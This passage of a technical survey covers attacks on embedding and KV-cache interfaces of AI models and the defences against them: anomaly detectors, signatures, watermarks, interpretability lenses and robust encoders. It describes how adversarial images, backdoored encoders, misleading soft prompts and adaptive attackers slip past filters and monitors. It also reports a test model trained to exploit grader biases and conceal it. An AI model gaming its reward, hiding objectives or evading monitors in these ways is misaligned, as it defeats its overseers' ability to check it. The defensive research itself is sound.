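With four agents built on a small Qwen model, the adversary succeeded 87.1% of the time against unprotected caches and 21.6% against caches protected by LCGuard. LCGuard lowered the agents' helpfulness score from 0.78 to 0.71. Adding random noise to the caches instead lowered helpfulness to 0.285, and the adversary still succeeded 33.2% of the time. Training the agents to keep secrets out of their written answers only reduced the adversary's success rate to 84.5%, because the private information was still in the cache.

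A higher β gives more privacy but makes the output less helpful. In another test, raising β from 0.25 to 2 reduced the adversary's success from 32% to 19.5% and lowered helpfulness from 0.73 to 0.535. The protection also depends on how capable the adversary is. Success rose from 28.5% with a small network to 36.5% with a larger one, and an attacker could train one that is larger still.

LCGuard does not protect against a malicious sender, who can skip the transformation or apply it to a harmful cache. Asif and colleagues tested it only on agents that share a model and left teams of different models to future work. Combining it with a mapper may be difficult because a mapper is meant to reproduce the target's normal vectors, from which the prompt is easy to recover.

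## Translating embeddings into words for inspection

LCGuard is designed to make a cache unreadable to outsiders, but an auditor who suspects an attack needs a readable description of vectors that text filters cannot check. Some methods label a vector with the words whose vectors are most similar to it, and others train a language model to describe it in sentences. Both can work fairly well on vectors from ordinary images and text. An attacker's vector is harder to describe because the attacker chose it for its effect, and it need not resemble those ordinary vectors.

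### Three ways to label a vector

Krojer and colleagues show that three labelling methods follow the same procedure. The auditor starts with a vector h and a list of reference vectors r₁, r₂ and so on, each with a label. A similarity function f gives each reference vector a score,

sⱼ = f(h, rⱼ),

and the method returns the labels with the highest scores.

EmbeddingLens takes its reference vectors from the token embedding table and compares them with h by cosine similarity. LogitLens takes them from the output matrix, which a language model uses after its last layer to score every vocabulary item as a possible next token. LogitLens compares by dot product, which grows with the length of the vectors. For LatentLens, their own method, the researchers ran 2.99 million image captions through each language model and stored the words' vectors from eight of its layers. Inside the model, a word's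 vector also reflects the words before it, so "clock" has a different vector in each caption, and LatentLens can return the whole caption as the label.

Suppose a visual token has the vector (3, 4) and each method has only two reference vectors.

| Method | One reference vector and its score | Another and its score | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | "roof" (4, 3): 0.96 | "clock" (0, 2): 0.80 | "roof" |
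| LogitLens | "the" (4, 0): 12 | "clock" (0, 1): 4 | "the" |
| LatentLens | "clock" in "a tower with a gold clock" (6, 8): 1.00 | "clock" in "working against the clock" (−4, 3): 0.00 | "a tower with a gold clock" |

LogitLens returns "the" only because the vector for "the" is long. The vector for "clock" points in a direction closer to that of the embedding being inspected. LogitLens also tends to show which word might come next rather than what the embedding represents. For example, in one test on a picture of written words, LogitLens returned "potato" for a visual token, while LatentLens returned "couch".

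### Results on ordinary images

Krojer and colleagues tested the three methods on 15 vision-language models, nine they assembled themselves and six existing ones. To judge each visual token, GPT-5 was given the picture, with a box around the token's area and its immediate surroundings, and the five best labels. It counted the token as interpretable if at least one label named something in the box, a related idea or something elsewhere in the picture. Averaged over all models and layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with LogitLens.

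The researchers compared the judge with human ratings of 1,020 cases and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance would produce agreement half the time, the judge and the human ratings agreed in 84% of cases. However, the standard was lenient. A token counted as interpretable even if four of its labels were irrelevant and one fit a distant part of the picture, so 68% is not the share of tokens that LatentLens described correctly.

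The results also varied by model, so an auditor can't assume the method will work equally well on a new system. LatentLens averaged 86% on Molmo-7B-D and 55 to 62% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but only 33 to 35% on two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

The token embedding table translates visual tokens poorly, partly because they do not resemble isolated words. Even before a visual token enters the language model's first layer, the text vectors most similar to it usually come from middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16, where the model has already combined each word with its context. An auditor who inspects vectors at the interface should therefore compare them with text vectors from deeper layers.

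Once its index is in memory, LatentLens takes about 29 milliseconds to run a search for each image. Building the index takes about 13 hours for each language model, and the index occupies 26 gigabytes. In a test on three models, an index with 1% of the stored vectors took up 250 megabytes and made 67% of tokens interpretable, compared with 72% for the full index.

### What the labels might reveal about an attack

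These tests used ordinary images, with no adversarial perturbations, soft prompts or backdoored components. Krojer and colleagues also did not study how the labels relate to the model's later behaviour. The methods' usefulness against attacks must therefore mostly be inferred from how each attack works.

EmbeddingLens should be able to recover the words of harmful requests despite the random noise that Dubey and colleagues added. If the noise is twice as long as a word's embedding and at right angles to it, the noisy vector still has a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, to the original. Unrelated words would normally be much further away, so the original word would probably remain the nearest. An operator could then turn the vectors back into text and run an ordinary filter on it.

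If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that its embedding matches a dog's, an accurate method will correctly label the visual tokens "dog". An auditor can detect the attack only by comparing that label with the photograph, and the model's own caption would reveal the same mismatch. Labels would be more useful when only part of the picture is misrepresented, or when the user's question doesn't call for a description.

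Backdoor infection, in which an image imitates the vector of a trigger word, might also be detectable. Ordinary visual tokens seldom lie very close to rows of the token embedding table, so an almost exact match would be suspicious even if the auditor did not know the trigger. But the auditor has to use the table from a trusted copy of the model, because the SOS attack stores the malicious vector in the table itself, as the entry for a chosen token. Comparing the vector with the altered table would give a perfect match but return only the token's harmless-looking name.

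Images optimized for a jailbreak without a target picture may produce vectors that have no sensible label. A missing label is not enough to identify an attack, because many vectors from ordinary images have none either. If LatentLens makes 55 to 62% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens interpretable, roughly 220 to 260 of the 576 tokens in a normal picture have no fitting description.

### Why every vector gets a label

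A nearest-neighbour search always returns the closest reference vector, even if it is unrelated to the query. If a random vector of 4,096 numbers is compared with a table of 32,000 rows that point in unrelated directions, the cosine similarities are approximately normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or 0.016. The largest of the 32,000 similarities is typically about four standard deviations above the mean, at 0.065. EmbeddingLens would return that row's token even though it has nothing to do with the vector.

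A larger collection of references does not solve this. LatentLens's index contains around 6 million vectors, and the best match by chance among them would still be only about 0.08. The choice of sentences can also make labels misleading. The captions describe everyday scenes, so a vector that represents an instruction to forward someone's e-mail might get its label from a caption about a woman at a desk.

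LogitLens can make a poor match look convincing. In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) convert its scores into probabilities:

p(v | h) = exp(s_v) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever h is, so a high probability shows only that a label scored higher than the others, and the label may still fit poorly. With only the two scores in the example above, "the" would have a probability of 99.97%, although the direction of "clock" matches the visual token better.

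A distance threshold would let the method return no label when even the best match is weak. Real embeddings share some directions, which makes unrelated vectors more similar, so an auditor would have to set the threshold by measuring ordinary inputs to the same model. The threshold would also have to be strict because each image has many tokens. If 0.1% of ordinary tokens fell below it independently of one another, 44% of images with 576 tokens would trigger at least one false alarm.

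A reconstruction check measures how much of the vector h the description accounts for. The auditor rebuilds a vector ĥ from the description alone and computes its squared distance from the original, ‖h − ĥ‖². A large error means the description has left something out. This can expose extra content that a distance threshold would miss because the vector still has a close neighbour.

### Soft prompts whose nearest words mislead

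Suppose that the token "garden" has an embedding t of length 1, and an attacker adds a vector u of length 0.3 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between t + u and t is

1/√(1 + 0.3²) = 0.96,

so the nearest word is still "garden" and the vector passes any reasonable distance threshold. But if a later layer multiplies the part along u by 20 and the part along t by 1, the added component contributes 6 to the result and the word only 1. The label depends on where most of the vector points, while the effect depends on which directions the model's weights amplify.

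Researchers disagree about how much the nearest words reveal about real soft prompts. According to Krojer and colleagues, Lester and colleagues (2021) sometimes found nearest words broadly related to the soft prompt's task, while Bailey and colleagues (2023) dispute the idea that soft prompts are word-like units. Kuratov's vectors for the same text were often no more alike than vectors for different texts, so there is little reason to expect them to share nearest words.

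Five labels also hold too little information to capture everything a vector can contain. Five tokens chosen from a vocabulary of 128,256 carry at most 85 bits, while Kuratov's team stored about 4,500 bits of random text in a single vector. Such a vector could contain a long passage, none of which appears in the labels.

An auditor can test the nearest-token labels for a soft prompt by replacing each of its vectors with the embedding of the nearest token and running the model again. If the model's behaviour changes, the labels did not account for the soft prompt's effect. The test does not reveal what that effect is, and if the prompt acts only on certain inputs, the auditor has to find those inputs first.

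### Lenses fitted to a model and comparisons with a clean copy

Some newer methods try to correct the mismatch between a model's inner layers and its output vocabulary. The Jacobian lens estimates how small changes to a layer's vectors affect the later output, averages these effects over many positions in text, and uses the average to translate the layer into vocabulary items. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. It groups similar vectors, fits a translation to each group, mostly discards the groups that give poor results, and filters out spurious words. In the developers' tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. However, the filter could hide signs of an attack from an auditor, because a word that is spurious in normal use could be the only sign of an abnormal vector.

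Developers can also train a model so that its vectors are easier to read. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki note that LogitLens often works poorly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL, because information about each part of the picture spreads from the visual tokens to the text tokens. Their training adds a penalty,

−mean log p(v | h) inside the object − mean log(1 − p(v | h)) outside it,

where v is the object's name and h is a visual token's vector at the last layer. The penalty is low when the tokens that cover a cat give "cat" a high probability and the other tokens give it a low one. The method needs training pictures with boxes around the objects but no change to the model's design. It gave clearer maps of where the model represents each object, while the model answered questions about images as well as before.

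BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2VEC-GEN*, do something similar for search embeddings. They append ten special tokens to a text and train the resulting vectors so that an unchanged language model can decode them into words. The decoded text is the answer the model would give, not the original input, so the vectors for a harmful question may decode to a refusal. The decoder also uses the ten vectors before the system averages them into the final embedding, so the decoded text would not reveal a change made only to the final embedding in a database.

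If a clean version of the suspect component exists, an auditor can examine the difference between the two. In *ProjLens*, the average shift in the visual tokens yielded the vocabulary items "I" and "m", which hinted at the refusal backdoor. The full visual tokens also represent the picture, which could have hidden this clue.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Each neuron in a model's feed-forward layers adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activity, to the model's internal state. Shone and Dunlap interpret a neuron from the passages that activate it most and from the words that the Jacobian lens gives for its vector. They then compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in test models, some of which had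 deliberate backdoors. The method is more promising for a suspicious low-rank adapter, whose base model is public, than for a connector trained from scratch.

### Translators that write sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train language models to describe vectors in a few short paragraphs. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an internal vector h in place of one token's embedding and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to rebuild the vector. The researchers first train both parts on summaries of text, then reward descriptions that reduce the average of

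‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output.

The share of variance explained is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average vector and 1 if it is perfect. The translators for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Something could be hidden in the remaining 20 to 40%. If ordinary vectors of length 1 had an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, the average squared reconstruction error would be 0.1 to 0.2. A malicious change that left a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original would have a squared length of only 0.04, so the auditor probably could not distinguish it from ordinary error.

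The two parts could also develop a private code, in which normal-looking descriptions carry extra information in their wording. The team tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and reordering their points. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

Many of the details were still false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the translation included a specific source that was not in the passage. Claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The team also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average, but the difference was too noisy to verify any single claim.

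Activation oracles answer an auditor's questions about a vector instead of writing a free-form description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such oracles and found that rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%, and that the oracles gave confident false answers. A question such as "Does this vector contain a hidden instruction?" also suggests an answer, a problem that unprompted descriptions avoid.

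### Translators in audits and monitoring

The translators have helped trace real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the translators' descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

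The team also tested the translators on a model with a hidden objective. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. AI agents equipped with a translator could identify the cause without access to the training data, while agents equipped with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks vectors down into learned features, could not do so reliably. The results depended on the layer, since output from a translator for a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the common cause. The test did not cover vectors that an attacker sends to an unaltered model.

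An auditor of an embedding interface would also have to retrain these translators to describe visual tokens at the model's input, because they read vectors from the middle or later layers. The translators are slow, since each description can approach 500 tokens. Describing all 576 visual tokens in one LLaVA picture could take nearly 288,000 tokens of output. Describing only a sample would take less computation but could miss a signal confined to a few tokens. In one of Fraser-Taliente's experiments, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response revealed this suspicion less often than reading the text did.

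The verbalizer is a language model that takes a vector as input, and an optimized vector can make a language model write a chosen text. An attacker with a copy of the verbalizer might therefore find a vector that manipulates the target model but gets a harmless description from the verbalizer. If the audit included a reconstruction check, the same vector would have to pass that too. Keeping the verbalizer's weights private would also make the attack harder.

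Anthropic's interpretability team also wants to use internal activity to catch misbehaviour as it happens. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey worries that models will do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so a monitor that reads only text may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal vectors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

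A monitor built to detect signs of misconduct in a model's own activity could miss an altered image that makes a well-behaved model describe the wrong object.

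## Anomaly detectors and signatures for vectors

Anomaly detectors and signatures both check vectors without translating them into words. A detector tests whether a vector looks unusual, while a signature shows whether a vector is unchanged since a known component produced it. A detector can examine vectors from any source, but an attacker may be able to make a harmful vector look normal. A signature reveals any change made after signing, but not whether the original vector was harmful.

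### Checks on length and distribution

The simplest detectors measure a vector's length. Brito and Baquero tried one on their team of specialists, which send KV caches to a coordinator. For each question, the filter compared the length of the key vectors in part of each specialist's cache with the median for its peers. It excluded at most one specialist, and only if that specialist's key vectors were more than 1.25 times as long as the median. The researchers chose this threshold after running the attacks.

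The filter excluded the malicious specialist on all 65 questions in the crude attacks, which used random numbers or enlarged vectors, and never excluded an honest one. The coordinator's correct answers rose from zero to 22 and 25, compared with 21 without an attack. The filter caught none of the 65 malicious caches from the attacker who had the coordinator's weights and knew about the filter. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, it again caught none, and correct answers fell from 47 to 16.

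A sanitizer trained to recognize abnormal caches did little better. It raised the number of correct answers from 8 to 11 out of 65 when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker took it into account, it excluded no malicious specialists, and the coordinator gave 6 correct answers, compared with 7 when specialists were excluded at random.

Detectors that model the whole distribution of stored embeddings have the same weakness. In Wanger's tests, they missed slight rotations, and an informed attacker could make altered vectors look more normal than clean ones.

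### Detecting altered images

Cropping or compressing an ordinary picture hardly changes what it shows, but it can disrupt an adversarial perturbation. Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, use this difference to detect altered images. They make ten copies of an image by cropping, masking, blurring or JPEG-compressing it, and run the original and the copies through the vision encoder. With z(x) for the original's embedding and z(Tₖ(x)) for that of copy k, they calculate

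score = (1/10) Σₖ sim(z(x), z(Tₖ(x))).

A high score means that the embedding hardly changed, so the image passes. The team set the threshold so that about 5% of clean images would fail, which requires no examples of attacks.

If an image fails, the vision-language model describes the original and all ten copies. A second check compares these descriptions and passes at most another 1% of clean images. For the remaining images, a larger language model writes a new description based on what most of the descriptions have in common.

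The main test used 1,000 photographs from the MS-COCO collection and three attacks that make a model misdescribe an image. Two of the attacks, MF-ii and MixAttack, use the target's own encoder, and the third, M-Attack, uses surrogates.

| Model | Clean images passed | MF-ii caught | MixAttack caught | M-Attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 96.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
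| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.0% | 98.7% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The newest model, Qwen3-VL, had the most false alarms and the most missed attacks, although Kadvil and colleagues say the missed images usually changed the caption only slightly. The new descriptions were fairly accurate. On LLaVA, MF-ii lowered the similarity between the model's captions and human ones from 0.72 to 0.27, and VALD restored it to 0.72. After M-Attack, VALD raised the similarity from 0.36 to 0.67.

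These attacks did not account for VALD, but one result suggests what an attacker who knew about the defence might achieve. M-Attack already uses random crops when it optimizes an image, and when the researchers made the copies using only crops, the defence did not improve the captions for M-Attack's images. The mixture of disturbances worked much better, but the researchers did not report testing it against an attack optimized for the whole mixture.

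*DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) combines two scores. The first uses a Fourier transform to separate an image's pixels into coarse and fine patterns, and reflects how much of the image's energy is in the fine patterns and how evenly it is spread. The second uses the change that masking causes in the encoder's embedding. The method averages the embeddings of 50 randomly masked copies of the image, subtracts the original's embedding, and measures the cosine similarity between this difference and the average difference for 32 known malicious images. Unlike VALD, DE-FIVE therefore needs examples of attacks.

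The team tested the detector on LLaVA-1.6 and Phi-3-Vision with two sets of images. One had 25 harmless images and 300 with hidden instructions, and the other had 200 harmless and 200 jailbreak images. Its AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.96 for both models on both sets, slightly higher than that of VLMGuard, an earlier detector that requires training. On LLaVA, the pixel score alone reached about 0.87 and the encoder score about 0.92.

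Zhong and colleagues chose the weights for the two scores using results on the same tests, which probably inflates the figures somewhat. With the weights chosen for hidden instructions, DE-FIVE did slightly worse than VLMGuard on jailbreak images. With the other weights, it beat VLMGuard on both sets. They did not report a test against attackers who knew about the detector, or a false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold.

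### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm a service if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million images, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious images and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It catches 95 attacks but raises 9,999 false alarms, so less than 1% of the flagged images are malicious.

If p is the share of inputs that are malicious, r the share of those that the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

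p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f).

For half the alarms in the example to be genuine, f would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 harmless images. DE-FIVE's tests were far too small to measure such a rate. With 25 harmless images, a single false alarm gives a rate of 4%.

Kadvil and colleagues report a precision of 1 against every attack, but they calculated it on sets that contained only malicious images, so every flagged image was certain to be malicious. The figure does not predict how often the detector would raise false alarms in a service that receives mostly harmless images.

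The damage from false alarms depends on what the service does with flagged images. Blocking 9,999 harmless pictures would annoy many users, and having people review them would take a lot of work. With VALD, a false alarm mainly adds processing time, because the user still gets an answer. An image takes 1.9 seconds if it passes the first check and 22.9 seconds if it goes through every stage. A million images would take about 22 days on one graphics card without false alarms, and a false-alarm rate of 5% would add about 12 days.

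### Signing stored embeddings

A signature can be verified without deciding what looks normal. The signer computes a cryptographic hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the data changes, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature.

Wanger's VectorPin applies this to vector databases. As soon as the embedding model has produced a vector from a text, the embedding service creates a record that contains

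- the hash of the text
- the hash of the vector, with its number format and length
- the name of the model and, optionally, a hash of its weights
- the time.

The service signs the record and stores it with the vector. A verifier later checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the record. It reports each kind of failure separately because a changed vector suggests tampering, while changed text may only mean that someone edited a document and forgot to embed it again.

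Every method of hiding data in a finished embedding changes its bytes, so a full signature check would catch the change no matter how much data the attacker hides. It would catch even the slight rotations that Wanger's detectors missed. Knowing how the check works doesn't help an attacker who lacks the private key.

However, the operator has to run the full check. VectorPin also allows a faster check that verifies only the signature on the record, which still succeeds if an attacker changes the vector but leaves the record alone.

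An attacker could also copy a text, its vector and its signature into another customer's collection, because a record is valid anywhere by default. Optional signed fields for the collection, the entry and the customer can prevent this. They would not stop someone from restoring an old version of the same entry, such as last year's refund policy, unless the verifier also rejected outdated records. VectorPin's documentation describes the software as an alpha version but the first version of the format as stable.

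### Authenticating caches

Brito and Baquero protect caches in transit with an HMAC, a fingerprint that only someone with a secret key can compute. The sender and receiver share the key k, and the sender attaches

tag = HMAC(k, manifest).

The manifest identifies the specialist, the session and the model, describes the cache's format, and includes hashes of the cache and of the specialist's written statement. The coordinator recomputes the tag and rejects the cache if the result differs. Because the manifest identifies the session, an attacker cannot reuse a cache from an earlier session.

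The check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. These figures come from replaying records of earlier experiments, which described the caches but did not contain all their values. In separate tests on actual arrays, the check rejected a single changed value, a wrong session and a wrong key.

The coordinator still has to answer the question after rejecting a cache. On the original 65 questions, ignoring the specialist gave 22 correct answers, while using its written statement gave 12. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the two policies gave 45 and 46 correct answers.

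A hash without a secret key can be enough to detect memory faults. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes storing a hash with each block of a shared cache in vLLM and checking it whenever the server reuses the block. If the hash does not match, the server recomputes the block. An attacker who could change both the block and its stored hash would defeat this check, so a cache that crosses an untrusted network needs a keyed hash.

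### KVMARK

*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) places a watermark in the cache itself. A secret key selects 16 of the 128 numbers in each key and value vector, along with a pattern of plus and minus signs. The sender changes the selected numbers slightly according to the pattern, and a verifier with the secret key checks for that pattern.

For example, suppose that four selected numbers are (2, 2, −1, −1), the signs are (+, −, +, −) and the strength of the mark is 0.1. The marked numbers are (2.1, 1.9, −0.9, −1.1). The verifier applies the signs and adds up the results:

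2.1 − 1.9 − 0.9 + 1.1 = 0.4

The unmarked numbers would have given 0. Dividing by the lengths of the marked vector and the sign vector gives a score of about 0.06.

KVMARK accepts a cache if its score is above 0.01. In tests with four agents built on Qwen3-4B, the average score across 1,500 unaltered handoffs was 0.307, and the lowest was 0.291. With the wrong key, the highest score was 0.007. The mark did not noticeably affect the agents' accuracy, which was 92.4% on school mathematics problems with the mark and 92.0% without it.

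Beheshti and Xu call the watermark fragile, meaning that altering the cache should break it. In their tests, alterations weakened the mark but did not remove it. In the four-number example, adding 1 to every marked number likewise leaves the sum at 0.4 and lowers the score only to about 0.05. The altered caches in the main tests all scored at least 0.036, so the 0.01 rule would have accepted them all. Beheshti and Xu count these cases as detections because the verifier still found the mark.

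Raising the threshold would not solve the problem, because a harmless change can lower the score more than an attack does. One attack reduced the agents' accuracy to 1.4% but left the average score at 0.302. Rounding the cache to 8-bit numbers, without any attack, lowered the average score to 0.296 and did not reduce accuracy.

Scores for individual layers are more informative. When Beheshti and Xu added noise to 17 layers, the average score fell in all 17 and did not change in the other 19. But they compared each altered cache with a clean copy of the same cache, which a receiver would not normally have. An operator would have to estimate normal scores for each layer in advance, and the researchers did not measure how well this would work for a single cache.

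KVMARK is better at showing where a cache came from. When the key also depended on the user's question, the verifier accepted only one of 500 caches copied from a different question. When it did not, the verifier accepted all 500. The watermark can also reveal that an agent has discarded earlier work. The first agent's mark was still present at the end of all 500 normal runs, but at the end of only three of the 500 runs in which the second agent ignored its input. An agent that reads its input and then adds malicious content would pass this test.

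### Valid signatures on malicious vectors

A correctly signed vector can still be malicious if its producer or its input is malicious. Suppose a company installs a retriever that an attacker has edited, as in DisarmRAG, to return a planted page for certain questions. The company's embedding service runs the retriever on the page and signs the resulting vector with its key. The text and vector match their hashes, the model has the expected name, and nobody changes the vector afterwards, so every check succeeds. The retriever still gives the language model the attacker's page when someone asks one of those questions.

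With a clean retriever, the attacker could submit a page worded to act as a hub, and the service would sign the page's vector too. Similarly, an encoder can correctly compute the embedding of an altered photograph, and a malicious specialist can attach a valid HMAC to a harmful cache.

A signature identifies who wrote a vector but doesn't show whether the vector fits its text, so attackers who control the program that writes to the database can sign a vector that has nothing to do with the text. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) recommends checking the fit by computing the embedding again and comparing it with the stored one. An operator can do this when new entries arrive, when copying a database to another site, or as a background audit.

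Recomputing the vectors would not catch the hub. It would also miss the edited retriever if the auditor used that same retriever to recompute them. Defending against a malicious component requires either a trusted copy to compare it with or tests before installation.

### Rounding and compression

Signature checks can also reject vectors that no one has tampered with. If a program stores the number 0.1 in 16 bits instead of 32, its value changes from about 0.1000000015 to 0.0999756. This hardly affects a search, but it produces a completely different hash. *HaloMark* (2026) points out that routine rounding and other processing change embeddings enough that a hash seldom still matches after normal use.

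VectorPin avoids some of these failures by fixing the byte order and allowing only 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, but it still needs the original vector. In Wanger's tests, the database Qdrant used 8-bit numbers to speed up searches but kept the 32-bit originals, so a verifier could check those. Product quantization, which replaces pieces of a vector with the closest entries in a small table, did not keep the originals. The vectors it returned had an average similarity of 0.76 or 0.88 to the originals, depending on the setting. An operator who uses this method could keep the originals elsewhere or sign the vectors after compressing them.

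Compression also makes recomputation harder. *Signed but Steerable* reports that comparing recomputed vectors with stored ones does not work for many compressed formats. It compares the compressed codes instead, which rejected no honest vectors in the samples tested.

HaloMark proposes a watermark that survives routine processing. Such a mark can help show where an embedding came from, but a mark that survives rounding may also survive a deliberate change of similar size and so fail to reveal it. KVMARK can raise a false alarm when a system removes tokens from a cache to save memory, because the remaining tokens no longer line up with its pattern.

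### Managing the keys

Anyone who steals VectorPin's private key can sign any vector and give the record any date. Wanger recommends keeping the key in a dedicated key-management service or hardware device that only the embedding service can use. Verifiers need only the public key, which does not have to be secret.

An operator can replace a key gradually by distributing the new public key, switching the embedding service to the new private key and accepting signatures from both the old and new keys for a time. If the old key is stolen, continuing to accept it would also mean accepting the thief's signatures. Removing it immediately would invalidate every legitimate signature made with it, so the operator would have to sign those entries again, preferably after recomputing their vectors from trusted texts.

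The sender and receiver of an HMAC share a secret key, so any machine that can verify a tag can also forge one. Giving each pair of machines its own key limits the damage if a machine is compromised. KVMARK derives each agent's key from a master secret, so stealing that secret exposes every agent's mark. Stealing one agent's key exposes only that agent's mark.

### Attacks against checks

The table assumes that the signing key is safe and that the verifier checks the complete vector or cache.

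| Attack | Anomaly detector | Signature or HMAC | Recomputing from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image | Catches most tested attacks; informed attackers untested | No: the encoder really produced the vector | No: the result is the same |
| Backdoored encoder, connector or retriever | Possibly, when the trigger is present | No, unless the component's file fails a comparison with a trusted release | Only with a clean copy of the component |
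| Stored vector changed after signing | Mainly large changes | Yes | Yes, if the change exceeds normal rounding differences |
| Mismatched vector signed by a compromised writer | Only if it looks unusual | No | Yes |
| Text worded to act as a hub | Often, with a scan designed for hubs | No | No: the vector matches the text |
| Old signed entry restored | No | Only if the verifier also checks the date or version | No, if the old text is restored too |
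| Soft prompt sent by a customer | Possibly, if it is far from all token embeddings | No: it shows only who sent the vectors | No: there may be no source text |
| Cache altered in transit | Crude changes only | Yes | Yes, but this loses the time saved by sending the cache |
| Malicious cache from the specialist itself | Crude changes only | No | Yes, if the receiver has the specialist's input |

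## Robust encoders, marked inputs and text-only boundaries

Detectors miss some attacks, and a signature on a vector does not help if an altered image has already misled the encoder. Developers can also change the system so that a malicious input does less damage even if undetected. They can train the encoder or the language model to resist small changes, mark which inputs are data, or stop passing free vectors.

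### FARE

Attacks on vision encoders work because a faint change to the pixels can move an image's embedding a long way. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, present a training method called FARE that keeps the embedding in place. It starts with a copy E′ of the original encoder E and minimizes, for each training image x,

L(x) = max ‖E′(x + δ) − E(x)‖², over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

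To estimate the maximum, the training program takes ten gradient steps on the pixels, searching for the change that moves the embedding furthest from the original. It then adjusts the encoder's weights to move the changed embedding back toward the original. Suppose the original embedding E(x) is (1, 0) and the worst change gives (0, 1), a loss of 2. If training moves the changed embedding to (0.9, 0.2), the loss falls to 0.05.

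The new encoder is trained to match the original encoder's output so that it can replace the original. An unaltered image is the case δ = 0, so a small loss also means that E′(x) is close to E(x). The connector and the language model then receive nearly the same vectors as before and need no retraining. An earlier method, TeCoA, does not keep the embeddings close to the originals. It trains the encoder to classify altered images by their cosine similarity to text labels, which does not constrain the lengths of the embeddings. LLaVA uses the vectors without normalizing their lengths, so changes in length can make its answers worse.

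FARE needs no labels, and its training took about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's average score on two captioning tests and two question-answering tests. The attacker had full access to the model. The averages are not percentages, because captioning scores can exceed 100.

| Encoder | Unaltered images | Attack with budget 2 | Attack with budget 4 |
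|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at budget 4 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at budget 2 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| FARE, trained at budget 4 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

Training at a budget of 4 lowered the score on unaltered images by 15%. The loss was greater on questions about text in images, where accuracy fell from 37.1% to 27.6%. An attack with the same budget still removed 60% of what was left.

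FARE does better against an attacker who wants the model to produce a particular sentence. With the original encoder, an altered street scene made LLaVA tell the user to visit a web address, but with FARE, LLaVA described a busy street. Schlarmann and colleagues found that only encoders trained at a budget of 4 fully resisted such attacks, so a developer who chooses the smaller budget to preserve accuracy gives up some of this protection.

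### Sim-CLIP and later encoders

In *Sim-CLIP*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) argue that squared distance measures meaning poorly in high-dimensional spaces. Their method instead maximizes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its altered version. The method holds each embedding fixed in turn and moves the other towards it, to keep the encoder from giving every image the same embedding.

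Both embeddings come from the encoder being trained, so nothing in Sim-CLIP's objective ties the result to the original encoder. Cosine similarity also ignores length, the weakness that Schlarmann and colleagues criticized in TeCoA. The objective therefore doesn't guarantee that the connector can use the new vectors, but in tests LLaVA could use them without any retraining of the connector or language model. Its captions for unaltered photographs scored 122.3 with Sim-CLIP and 121.9 with the original encoder.

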